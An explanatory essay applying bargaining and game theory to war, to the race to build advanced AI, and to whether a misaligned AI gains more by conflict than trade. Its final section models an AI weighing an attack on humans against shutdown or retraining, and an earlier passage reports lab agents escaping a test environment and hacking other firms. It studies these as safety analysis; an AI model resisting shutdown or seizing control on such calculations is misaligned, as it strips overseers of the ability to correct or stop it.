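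Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 fits this account. Many Russians looked down on the Japanese army, which had kept its strength secret. Japan couldn't easily correct them. They had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

Other evidence counts against secrets as a general explanation for war. If leaders lack information about the enemy's strength, they should become less confident of winning when the enemy refuses to back down. Fearon knew of no international crisis in which this clearly happened, although leaders often revise their view of how willing the enemy is to fight. He suggests that leaders may disagree about the odds mainly because wars are too complicated for them to predict.

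Secrets are also a poor explanation for long wars. Powell cites a count in which 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. After five years, the fighters usually know each other's strength and tactics well. Powell also points to Britain's approach to Hitler. In 1938 British officials were unsure how much Hitler wanted, and they made concessions hoping to satisfy him. By late August 1939 they knew more, and the foreign secretary could see no way of accommodating him, so better information had made war more likely. Hitler may have doubted that Britain would fight for Poland, but that can hardly explain why he was still preparing to invade Britain in the summer of 1940.

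### Stakes that nobody can divide

The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. In theory the candidates could have taken turns as king, but this would have broken too many conventions to work. Fearon still doubts that indivisible stakes explain many wars, because states can pay each other or link one issue to another. For example, the United States bought Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

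Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is never a separate cause of war. Two equally strong sides could toss a coin for the prize. Each would then expect a payoff of 0.5, compared with 0.4 from a war, which offers the same odds but reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. But the loser of the toss could refuse to hand over the prize and fight after all. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both sides but one of them can't guarantee that it will keep its word.

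### The advantage of striking first

The gunslingers have a commitment problem too, because each would gain by breaking the peace first. A peaceful deal has to give each side at least as much as it could get from a surprise attack. If A wins with probability f when it attacks first and s when B does, the range of stable deals shrinks to between f − c and s + c, and it disappears once f − s exceeds 2c. For example, if the sides are equally matched and c is 0.1, stable deals give A between 0.45 and 0.55 when the attacker wins 55 percent of the time, but no deal is stable when the attacker wins 65 percent of the time.

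European leaders in July 1914 had extreme beliefs about the advantage of striking first, so their crisis should be a good test of whether that advantage can rule out a peaceful deal. Fearon finds no sign that they thought one side would want to attack regardless of the deal they reached. They had lived in peace with the same weapons for years, and the advantage of moving first began to worry them only late in the crisis. He concludes that this advantage made war more likely by narrowing the range of acceptable deals, but that other causes were also needed.

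### Attacking before a rival grows stronger

A declining power may attack because its rising rival can't commit to being moderate later. Let p1 be the rising side's chance of winning a war today and p2 its chance from the next round on. The winner keeps the stake permanently, and payoffs are weighted averages over all rounds, with each round counting δ times as much as the one before.

1. By attacking now, the declining side gets 1 − p1 − c.
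2. If it waits, the rising side can offer it the whole stake in this round, which makes up a share 1 − δ of the average.
3. From the next round on, the rising side could get p2 − c by fighting, so it won't keep any promise that leaves it with less. The declining side can count on at most 1 − p2 + c.

The declining side therefore attacks if 1 − p1 − c > (1 − δ) + δ(1 − p2 + c).

Suppose c is 0.1, δ is 0.9 and the rising side's current chance of winning, p1, is only 0.2. If its later chance, p2, will be 0.8, the declining side gets 0.70 by attacking now and at most 0.37 by waiting, so it attacks. If p2 will be only 0.4, the declining side can get up to 0.73 by waiting, so peace is possible. War becomes unavoidable once p2 exceeds about 0.43.

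This condition follows Powell in assuming that the rising side will later settle for the least it would accept. In Fearon's version, the rising side uses its new strength to take everything above the declining side's war payoff, so the last term becomes 1 − p2 − c and the model predicts war much sooner.

| Rising side's later chance of winning | Attack now | Wait, if the rising side later takes its minimum | Wait, if it later takes all it can |
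|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (no change) | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

So a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 is compatible with peace if the declining side expects generous terms later, but brings war if that side expects hard bargaining. An observer who knew the exact military balance would still have to guess which the declining side expects.

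The speed of a rise in power matters as well as its size. Even with generous terms, a rise from 0.2 to 0.8 in six equal steps brings war, because the declining side gets 0.70 from fighting and 0.64 from waiting. In twelve equal steps, war is avoidable because waiting can bring 0.78. The declining side collects concessions for longer and loses little bargaining power in any one round.

Patience makes this problem worse, although it makes grim trigger work better. If the rising side's chance of winning will go from 0.2 to 0.5, a patient declining side (δ = 0.9) attacks, because even generous terms would give it only 0.64. A less patient one (δ = 0.5) can get 0.80 by taking the whole stake now and accepting less later.

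The attacker in this model fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger, and it need not fear a later attack. Neither side is mistaken about the other's strength or aims. A rising state could avoid the war by giving up some of its new strength. By an old custom of European diplomacy, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too, which Fearon interprets as this kind of concession.

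Germany's position in 1914 resembles the model. Its leaders feared that Russia's army was growing too fast, and Austria feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans. Even if Russia had promised restraint, it couldn't have bound itself to keep the promise. The historian A. J. P. Taylor even claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, so fear of decline probably did more to make them willing to risk a war than to make them want one. The scholar Jack Levy argues that such fears are rarely enough to cause a war by themselves.

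The stake itself can be a source of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. But Fearon showed that if each piece of land changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, the stronger side can take the land bit by bit without a fight. War requires a jump in the odds, which control of a mountain pass might bring. Powell calculates that if war destroys 20 percent of the stake, the jump has to be 25 percentage points to guarantee war, and he thinks few pieces of territory would shift the odds that much.

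### When defensive arms provoke others

States that want only to keep what they have can still frighten each other into an arms race. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, describes how many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same ships could seize German colonies and stop German trade.

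According to Jervis, this dilemma arises mainly from the fear of cooperating while the other side defects. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what others do and get by with fewer weapons, which alarms its neighbours less. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, an island with a stable government, took a relaxed view of upheavals on the Continent. Austria, which had strong powers on its borders, claimed a right to intervene in its neighbours' politics.

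The outcome also depends on whether it is easier to attack or to defend. Suppose one state spends 100 million on new forces. If defending is easier, so that each response needs to be only half the size of the last to restore safety, its rival spends 50 million and their combined spending levels off at 200 million. If attacking is easier, so that each response has to be one and a half times the last, they spend 100 million, 150 million, 225 million and so on until one of them runs out of money or attacks. The dilemma also eases when states can buy weapons that are useful only for defence, because these threaten nobody.

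Beliefs about this balance can matter even when they are wrong. Bismarck's quick victories had convinced European leaders that attackers had the advantage, so before 1914 they recruited allies in advance, armed heavily and planned to move first. The war then became a stalemate in which defenders had the advantage. Jervis contrasts the armies with the navies, where everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal guns favoured the defender, and each side prepared to defend itself when war came. This contrast is better evidence that beliefs affected behaviour than the arms race alone, because the same governments acted differently in the same crisis where they thought defence was easier.

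The 1930s show the danger of applying the idea too widely. British leaders treated Hitler as an insecure ruler with limited grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War. Jervis says this policy would have suited a Germany that wanted to keep the peace, but that it helped destroy Europe.

Fearon objects that mutual fear doesn't explain why two states fight instead of bargaining. If each would attack only because it expects the other to, they are in a Stag Hunt, and he finds it far-fetched that two governments couldn't resolve that by talking. Jervis is less optimistic because governments change and today's leaders can't bind their successors, which would make the security dilemma another commitment problem.

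### Producing and fighting without property rights

*Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) reviews models in which two sides divide their resources between arms and production and can fight over their combined output. In a simple version, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the arms.

Suppose the richer side has 120 units of resources and the poorer has 80. In equilibrium, each puts 50 into arms. Together they produce 100 with the rest, and each expects to get 50. If both could rely on keeping what they made, neither would need arms, and the richer side would have 120 and the poorer 80.

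The two sides arm equally because each unit of arms takes one unit out of the common pot, whichever side builds it. The richer side therefore puts its extra resources into production, and its rival has an even chance of taking the output. *The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) uses this mechanism to explain why weaker contenders often gain ground on stronger ones. Poorer sides put a larger share of their resources into fighting. The richer side gains relative to the poorer only when conflict is decisive enough, meaning that a small advantage in arms greatly improves the odds of winning.

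A very poor side may even prefer lawlessness to secure property rights. If the resources are 160 and 40, the poorer side puts all 40 into arms and the richer side puts in about 49, so the richer side wins only 55 percent of the time. The poorer side's expected payoff is about 49, more than the 40 it could have made and kept under secure property rights.

Being good at production is also a disadvantage in this model. Suppose each side has 100 units of resources, but one produces four times as much with each unit. The more productive side gives up more output for every weapon, so it buys only half as many as its rival and loses two times out of three. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, derives a similar result, in which power falls as productivity rises. Garfinkel and Skaperdas see the same pattern in much of human history, when kings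 and knights lived well by controlling violence rather than by producing anything.

Armed sides can both prefer settling to fighting. If war would destroy 20 percent of the 100 units at stake, two equally armed sides can each expect 40 from fighting and 50 from an even split. But they have already used half their resources on the arms that determine the terms. They arm less if extra weapons barely change the odds of winning. Skaperdas finds that even parties who meet only once can avoid conflict, though one may still dominate the other. *The Costs of Conflict* argues that cooperation is also more likely if war destroys more when the sides have more arms, which seems a realistic assumption.

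Over a longer period, war can become attractive because victory ends the need to arm. Suppose two sides with 100 units of resources each settle for 50 each in every round. A war would destroy half of this round's output, but the winner would take over all 200 units and never need weapons again. With an even chance of winning, each side expects 25 in this round and 100 in every later one, which is better than settling if the discount factor δ is above one third. This works only if the loser can't recover and no new rival appears.

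President Eisenhower considered a similar argument in 1953. He worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would "either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship, and that the United States might have a duty to start the war at the best moment. It never did, although the Soviet nuclear arsenal went on to grow enormously. American leaders may have thought that a war would cost more than decades of deterrence, or they may have had moral or political objections that the models leave out. We can't tell which, because nobody has an independent measure of the costs they had in mind. The economic models also lack measurements. As of 2006, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of how arms translate into chances of winning, and all these results depend on that relation.

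## Whether the race to build advanced AI is a Prisoner's Dilemma

A country or company that slows its AI research for safety may lose to a rival that doesn't, so people often call the race to build advanced AI a Prisoner's Dilemma. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when that description is accurate. In their RAND model, two countries try to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work.

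### Two prizes and a shared risk

Each country chooses once between a cautious pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risks. The payoffs depend on four numbers:

- A is the value of developing AGI first.
- B is the value of coming second and using the technology later.
- x is the chance that a cautious country beats an accelerating one, which is less than one half.
- c is the cost to each country if either accelerates, for example because the AGI might escape control or the race might lead to war.

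If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. With caution as cooperation, this gives:

- R = (A + B)/2
- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- P = (A + B)/2 − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

Accelerating raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B), whether or not its rival accelerates. If the rival is cautious, accelerating also lowers the country's payoff by c. If the rival is already accelerating, both countries bear c anyway. Fear is therefore always present in this model, while greed is present only if (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c. When greed is present, the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma. When c is larger, the race is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, with the payoffs of a Stag Hunt.

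Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. Accelerating then raises the expected prize by 0.2 × 80 = 16.

| Cost of acceleration | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66 | 60 | 50 | 34 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 30 | 46 | 60 | 30 | 14 | Stag Hunt |
| 10 if one accelerates, 30 if both do | 66 | 60 | 30 | 34 | Chicken |

The last row changes the assumption by Abraham and colleagues that a second accelerator adds no danger. They mention added danger only as a possible extension of their model, but it seems at least as realistic, since two reckless projects give two chances of an accident. Each country then has a reason to make itself look unstoppable, as in any game of Chicken.

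Even in a Stag Hunt, the countries need some trust in each other. With a cost of 30, caution is the better choice only if a country thinks its rival is at least 53 percent (16/30) likely to be cautious too. If the cost were 160, 10 percent would be enough.

### A race that ends when the technology arrives

Countries can change their pace from year to year, so Abraham and colleagues also let the game repeat. An ordinary repeated game doesn't fit, because once somebody has AGI there is no later round in which to punish them. In their version, AGI fails to arrive in each round with probability p, and the countries then collect interim earnings from ordinary AI products and choose again. A country earns C per round if both are cautious, D if both accelerate, and F if it accelerates alone. If both use grim trigger, caution is stable when

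c + p(C − D)/(1 − p) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

Suppose first that interim earnings are the same whatever the countries do. The condition then simplifies to c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B). Once a country breaks the agreement, both countries accelerate until the end, so the country that broke it gets a head start for only one round and makes a dangerous AGI certain. With the numbers from the Prisoner's Dilemma row, caution is stable if the chance that AGI arrives in a given round is below 10/16, or 62.5 percent. If the cost were only 1, the chance would have to be below about 6 percent.

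As with cartels, a round lasts until the other side notices and responds. AGI is unlikely to arrive within a round that lasts a month, but it may well arrive within one that lasts three years.

Interim earnings can remove the dilemma. Suppose accelerating together brings each country 2 more per round than caution, and p is 0.9. Each can then expect 18 in extra earnings before AGI arrives, which outweighs the cost of 10, so both prefer racing together and the game is a Deadlock. Abraham and colleagues emphasise the opposite case, in which caution earns more before AGI arrives and so makes cooperation stable when AGI is far away. Which case is more realistic depends on whether customers reward speed or reliability.

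### More teams and better information

An earlier model treats safety as a matter of degree. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, each team has a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first AI, and its safety level is the chance that the AI works as intended and not disastrously. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2 and e is 1, so that losing is as bad as a disaster:

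| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually raise the danger because each has a smaller chance of winning safely and so loses less by taking risks. Information raises it because a team that knows it is weak, or knows that a rival is close behind, has a reason to skimp on safety. When everyone knows everyone's skill, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e (up to a maximum of 1). A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival therefore accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster.

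Both results have exceptions. If teams know only their own skill, and skill matters much more than corner-cutting (μ = 10), increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 percent, because the winner is then almost certainly a skilled team that has no need to cut corners. When both μ and e are low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's skill than only their own.

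The model also limits how bad a disaster can be. Since e can't exceed 1, no team considers a disaster worse than the worst possible defeat. The model therefore doesn't describe a government that fears human extinction more than losing to a rival.

### The race as a problem of trust

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from such a government. They discuss artificial superintelligence, or ASI, which would far exceed human ability at nearly all mental tasks. People who want the United States to race for it usually assume that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and argue that they make racing a bad idea, for three reasons:

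1. A nuclear-armed rival that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack the project before it is finished, as in the models of preventive war.
2. A system powerful enough to defeat a superpower's army would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and a race leaves less time to prevent that.
3. Whoever controls the system could overpower their own country's courts, parliament and voters.

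If these dangers are large, each state prefers mutual restraint even to winning the race, and races only if it expects the other to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, another name for the Stag Hunt. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state, racing alone 2, racing together 1 and holding back alone 0. A state with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 11 percent likely to do the same, so even verification that is far from perfect could give it enough confidence to hold back.

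Another example in the same paper requires much more trust. The United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds ASI. If it doesn't, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build ASI, which it considers as bad as losing control. Building is then the safer choice. The United States would hold back only if it were at least 90 percent sure that China would too. Neither example assumes a greedy government, but they require such different amounts of trust that calling the race a trust problem leaves open how hard it is to solve.

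Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let the cost of losing control take any value and ask which game results. In their model, a state that pauses develops ASI with complete safety if it wins, while a state that races is faster but has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. They measure the cost of a catastrophe in multiples of the value of a safe victory. For two equally capable states, their formulas give these thresholds:

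| | Both race if the cost is below | Both pause without needing trust if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, skill mostly decides | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, luck matters more | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Winner's advantage 30% smaller, skill mostly decides | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, the states are in a Stag Hunt. Above the second threshold, a state does best to pause even if its rival races, because only the winner's methods matter and a careful state can still prevent a catastrophe by winning. This never happens in the RAND model, where the careful state suffers the full loss even if it wins.

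When one state is ahead, it may be willing to pause while its rival keeps racing. In the winner-takes-all case where skill mostly decides the outcome, a state whose lead gives it an 88 percent chance of winning if both pause will pause once the cost exceeds 1.4, whatever its rival does. The weaker state keeps racing until the cost exceeds 3.6, because gambling is its only real chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call the range between these two thresholds "Subversion".

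Their pause is unusually attractive, though, because a state that pauses can still build ASI without risk. If a real pause meant nobody got the benefits for decades, the thresholds would be higher.

### Companies that can see each other

Companies can change their research plans within weeks, while states may take years to change course. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI companies that can speed up or stop development at any moment. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the companies' top speed. Whenever the leading company's AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster may permanently end both companies' profits. Racing means developing AI at top speed, and pacing means staying level with safety research.

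For example, suppose that at top speed a company's own progress raises its profits by 20 percent a year and its rival's progress lowers them by 10 percent. Safety research moves half as fast. If both race instead of pacing, their profits each grow 5 percentage points faster. A company that paces while its rival races gives up 10 points. If the annual risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, there are three possibilities:

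- Below 5 percent, both companies earn more by racing, and lasting restraint isn't an equilibrium.
- Between 5 and 10 percent, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and both companies prefer pacing.
- Above 10 percent, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't.

The first case resembles a Deadlock and the second a Stag Hunt. Neither is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each company sees immediately when the other speeds up and can respond.

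Secrecy brings back the temptation to race. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that develop models internally and release them later, so that a rival sees progress only after a delay. If the companies discount future profits at 30 percent a year and the annual risk is 6 percent, pacing is sustainable only if the delay is shorter than about ten and a half months. If the annual risk is 9 percent, pacing is sustainable with delays of up to six years. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can gain by committing to reveal internal progress early, for instance by admitting outside evaluators.

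This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that information about rivals is dangerous. In their model, teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can only make them more afraid of losing. Companies that choose repeatedly can also use the information to enforce restraint. Real developers do choose repeatedly, which favours openness if they have an agreement to enforce. Without one, news of a rival's breakthrough may make everyone hurry.

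The companies in this model also lose only their own profits in a disaster, so a 4 percent annual risk that both would accept could be far too high for everyone else.

### When safety rules help

A rule that slows everyone down is useful when developers would otherwise take risks that leave the group worse off. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) work out when safe development is best for the group and when it spreads as developers copy whoever does best. What is best for the group differs from what spreads only under certain conditions. If the prize is close, developers who ignore safety tend to win, and a rule can help. If the prize is far away and the risk of a setback is low, the group may gain from more risk-taking, and a strict rule would then do harm.

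The RAND model can't produce that second result, because speed in the model affects only who wins. But suppose both countries gain 15 from having the technology sooner, perhaps through earlier medical cures. If each loses 10 by accelerating, both end up with 65 when they accelerate together, compared with 60 if both are cautious. A treaty that enforced caution would leave each worse off by 5.

Experiments suggest that people in a race respond more to their opponent than to the size of the risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps, but unsafe choices raised the chance of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. People were about equally reckless whether the maximum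 was 60 or 90 percent, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and the effect of being behind was significant in only some of their analyses. The response to an opponent's choice is better supported, and suggests that visible restraint by one side may encourage the other to hold back. However, the setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, unlike a disaster that hits everyone. The finding also may not carry over to races that AI systems help to run. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that language models playing the same game follow more extreme policies than people do.

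### The case for racing

People who favour racing may accept this argument but disagree about the payoffs. If the winner can dominate everyone else, coming second could be worse than anything in the RAND example. With B at −100 instead of 20, accelerating raises the expected prize by 40, so even a shared cost of 30 leaves the countries in a Prisoner's Dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly assumes that states value their capability relative to their rivals' more than absolute safety. It adds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while misaligned AI is a more distant one.

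People who favor racing may expect the rival to race whatever happens. Accelerating is then the best reply in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, so someone who agrees with Katzke and Futerman about the payoffs could still recommend a race. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed out that the head of Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence soon after public figures had called for a ban. The institute warned that a one-sided pause would give China an enormous advantage.

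A third argument is that a large lead makes the race safer, since the leader can slow down near the end without being overtaken. Armstrong and colleagues' formula supports this when every team knows its position in the race. The main reason for doubt is that a team far behind may gamble more, like the weaker state in Roussel and colleagues' model. A lead also improves safety only if the leader actually uses it for that purpose.

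These arguments are weakest where they assume that the winner takes everything. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing race models for relying on that assumption, and points out that open and commercial AI models already coexist and serve different users. If AGI develops in the same way, B may not be far below A.

On the other side, Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, ranks governing transformative AI as a harder coordination problem than climate change or nuclear weapons. But he bases the ranking on his own scores. His proof that the race has a single bad equilibrium also assumes that accelerating is the better choice whatever the others do, which is the point in dispute.

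### What the events of 2026 suggest about the payoffs

If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead can grow quickly, which lowers x and raises A − B. Suppose x falls from 0.3 to 0.2 and A − B doubles to 160. Accelerating then raises the expected prize by 48 instead of 16. With the cost c at 10, grim trigger works only if the chance that AGI arrives in a given round is below 21 percent, compared with 62.5 percent before. Faster research also allows more progress before a rival notices the acceleration. But if self-improving AI is harder to control, c rises too, and if c exceeds 48, the race is a Stag Hunt again.

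There are signs of such a speed-up. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company also warned that AI might be getting close to building its own successors without real human oversight. But the share of code is a poor measure of x or A, because computing power or the time experiments take may also limit research.

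Close rivals affect the payoffs in two opposite ways. Axios reports that American labs and officials fear losing the lead to China, whose freely downloadable models are closing the gap. A small lead leaves less room for caution. But if followers can copy the winner cheaply, second place becomes more valuable. Raising B from 20 to 70 in the RAND example cuts the gain from accelerating to 6, and the first row of the table becomes a Stag Hunt. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a crackdown on companies that train their models on other companies' outputs on an industrial scale. A crackdown would protect the leader's head start but also make winning more valuable.

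People probably see an AI accident as more harmful than they used to. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. So a leading lab can pause training on its own, at least briefly, when its own systems cause the trouble. Roussel and colleagues also see rising concern in polls, expert letters and the AI safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. But the companies and governments in the race may weigh the danger differently from the public. Axios estimates that about 40 percent of the American stock market is tied to hopes for AI, so the money to be made during the race may favour speed.

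A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives. They said competitive pressure kept any lab from slowing down alone. In September Amodei argued for pacing too, and Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea.

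The statement fits a Stag Hunt as well as it fits "the classic prisoner's dilemma", which is what Axios calls the labs' position. The signatories say that everyone might be better off slowing down together (R > P) and that slowing down alone is worse than racing (P > S), but both are true in either game. Only in a Prisoner's Dilemma would a lab still race if it could see that all the others had slowed down (T > R). Public support for pacing is weak evidence of what a lab would do then, because a lab that planned to cheat would say the same. Plous's Soviet declarations were weak evidence for the same reason. Critics warn that government intervention might mainly protect the companies that are already ahead, in which case the labs would be cooperating at their customers' expense.

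Verification would make such promises easier to believe. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The signatories seem to think the existing tools aren't good enough. Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic because building ASI would take huge data centres that rivals could easily detect. They concede that this could change if developers learned to train ASI across many scattered sites or with much less computing power. Rivals who detect a data centre also can't tell from that how fast the research inside it is going, and an agreement on pacing would have to limit that speed.

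Labs could reveal more about their own payoffs by admitting outside inspectors before their rivals do. A lab would gain from going first in a Stag Hunt, where the others would follow, but not in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because the lab might only be protecting trade or military secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite research that attributes the rarity of arms control treaties to the risk that inspectors will learn such secrets.

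## Whether a misaligned AI would gain more by conflict than by trade

A misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend, could trade with people for what it wants or try to take it by force. Let W be the value to the AI of winning a conflict, L the value of losing, and V the value of peaceful trade. If its chance of winning is p, it expects pW + (1 − p)L from conflict, so conflict pays when

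p > (V − L)/(W − L).

Suppose winning a conflict is worth 100 to the AI, after subtracting its losses from the fighting, and losing is worth 0. If trade is worth 10, the AI gains more on average by conflict when its chance of winning is above 10 percent. If trade is worth 60, that chance has to be above 60 percent. An AI that would probably lose can therefore still be dangerous if it would gain little from trade.

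The more likely an AI thinks it is to be shut down, the less it expects to gain from peace. Under the table's assumptions, trade is worth 60 to the AI if people leave it running, and shutdown is as bad for it as losing a conflict.

| Chance that people shut it down anyway | Value of peace | Conflict pays if the chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 60% |
| 50% | 30 | 30% |
| 90% | 6 | 6% |
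| 100% | 0 | 0% |

In the last row, threats of punishment don't help, because a failed attack leaves the AI no worse off than obedience would.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma between humans and AI

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026), an article in the Virginia Law Review, models this choice for both sides. The model covers AI systems of very roughly human ability, which might defeat humanity but can't be sure of it. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. A human attack may be as simple as shutting the AI down or retraining it to have other goals. An AI attack is anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their goals. The human payoff comes first in each cell.

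| | AI ignores | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans ignore** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| **Humans attack** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, so the two sides are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Salib and Goldstein base the human payoffs on the position of the company that owns the AI. If the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent, a replacement with an 80 percent overlap is worth much more to the company, and the law lets it switch. The AI can't reach its goal once it is turned off. It also has to expect police and governments to side with the company, which gives it a reason to disempower them too. Both sides aim for a permanent victory because a surviving enemy could strike back.

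The result depends heavily on the advantage of striking first. Peace produces 6,000 in total, but each side has a reason to attack unless it gets at least 5,000, so no division of the 6,000 is stable. If a successful surprise attack were worth only 2,500, because the AI would lose the people who run its power stations and humans would lose the AI's work, the game would be a Stag Hunt. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a Stag Hunt or Chicken could also describe the situation. They chose the Prisoner's Dilemma partly because it is the hardest to solve, which makes it a good test of a remedy but isn't evidence that it matches the situation.

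Treating humans and AIs as two players is also a simplification. Salib and Goldstein defend it for the AI side by arguing that copies with the same goals may act as one, and that the first such system may crowd out others. But they also describe how human interests diverge. The company gets the benefit of a shutdown while everyone shares the risk of retaliation, so the company may attack when humanity as a whole would do better to wait.

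Having many AI systems could make peace either harder or easier. If 100 unrelated systems each have a 1 percent chance of deciding to attack, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one does. But an attacker would also have to expect resistance from AIs that benefit from peace.

### Why a right not to be harmed may not be enough

A law could forbid owners to delete an AI or change its goals while still letting them make it work for them. Salib and Goldstein represent such a right with these payoffs, again with humans first:

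| | AI obeys | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans leave it alone** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| **Humans exploit it** | 3,500, 1,500 | 1,000, 1,000 |

Humans do better by exploiting the AI whatever it does, and with the right, an exploited AI does better by obeying. The right therefore seems to prevent conflict, but only while humans exploit the AI. If they left it alone, it would gain by attacking them.

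Salib and Goldstein object that this peace is fragile. If a surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans can't keep more than 3,000 and also give the AI the 1,000 it needs to obey. They are right that no version of the right can then produce a safe equilibrium, but it could still reduce the danger a great deal. Suppose humans keep 2,799 and the AI gets 1,200. Neither side then has a single best choice, and in the only equilibrium the AI attacks about one time in six, whereas without the right it always attacks. If the AI gets 1,001 and humans keep 2,998, it attacks about one time in 500. Real players are unlikely to randomise so precisely, so these figures shouldn't reassure anyone much.

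The other objection, that the promise isn't credible, is stronger. Whatever humans give the AI under such a right reduces their own share, so they always have a reason to take it back. An AI that expects this will attack while it can.

### How trade could make peace pay

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which companies already have. Courts could then enforce sales between people and AIs as they do other sales. In the model, each side gets a payoff of 3 from a deal that both keep.

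A contract between humans and an AI not to destroy each other wouldn't work, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. The proposal therefore relies on many small deals. For example, an AI might invent a vaccine in exchange for computing power to use as it likes. After 1,667 deals worth 3 to each side, both have earned 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack.

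That calculation ignores discounting. With enough discounting, no number of deals is sufficient, although Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would in general only increase the number needed. With a continuation weight of δ per deal, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At a δ of 0.999, the series is worth 3,000. With one deal a day, a δ of 0.9994 compounds to about 0.80 a year, so an otherwise perfectly patient AI would gain by attacking if it saw more than a 20 percent chance each year of losing its rights. More frequent or more valuable trade would make up for a larger risk.

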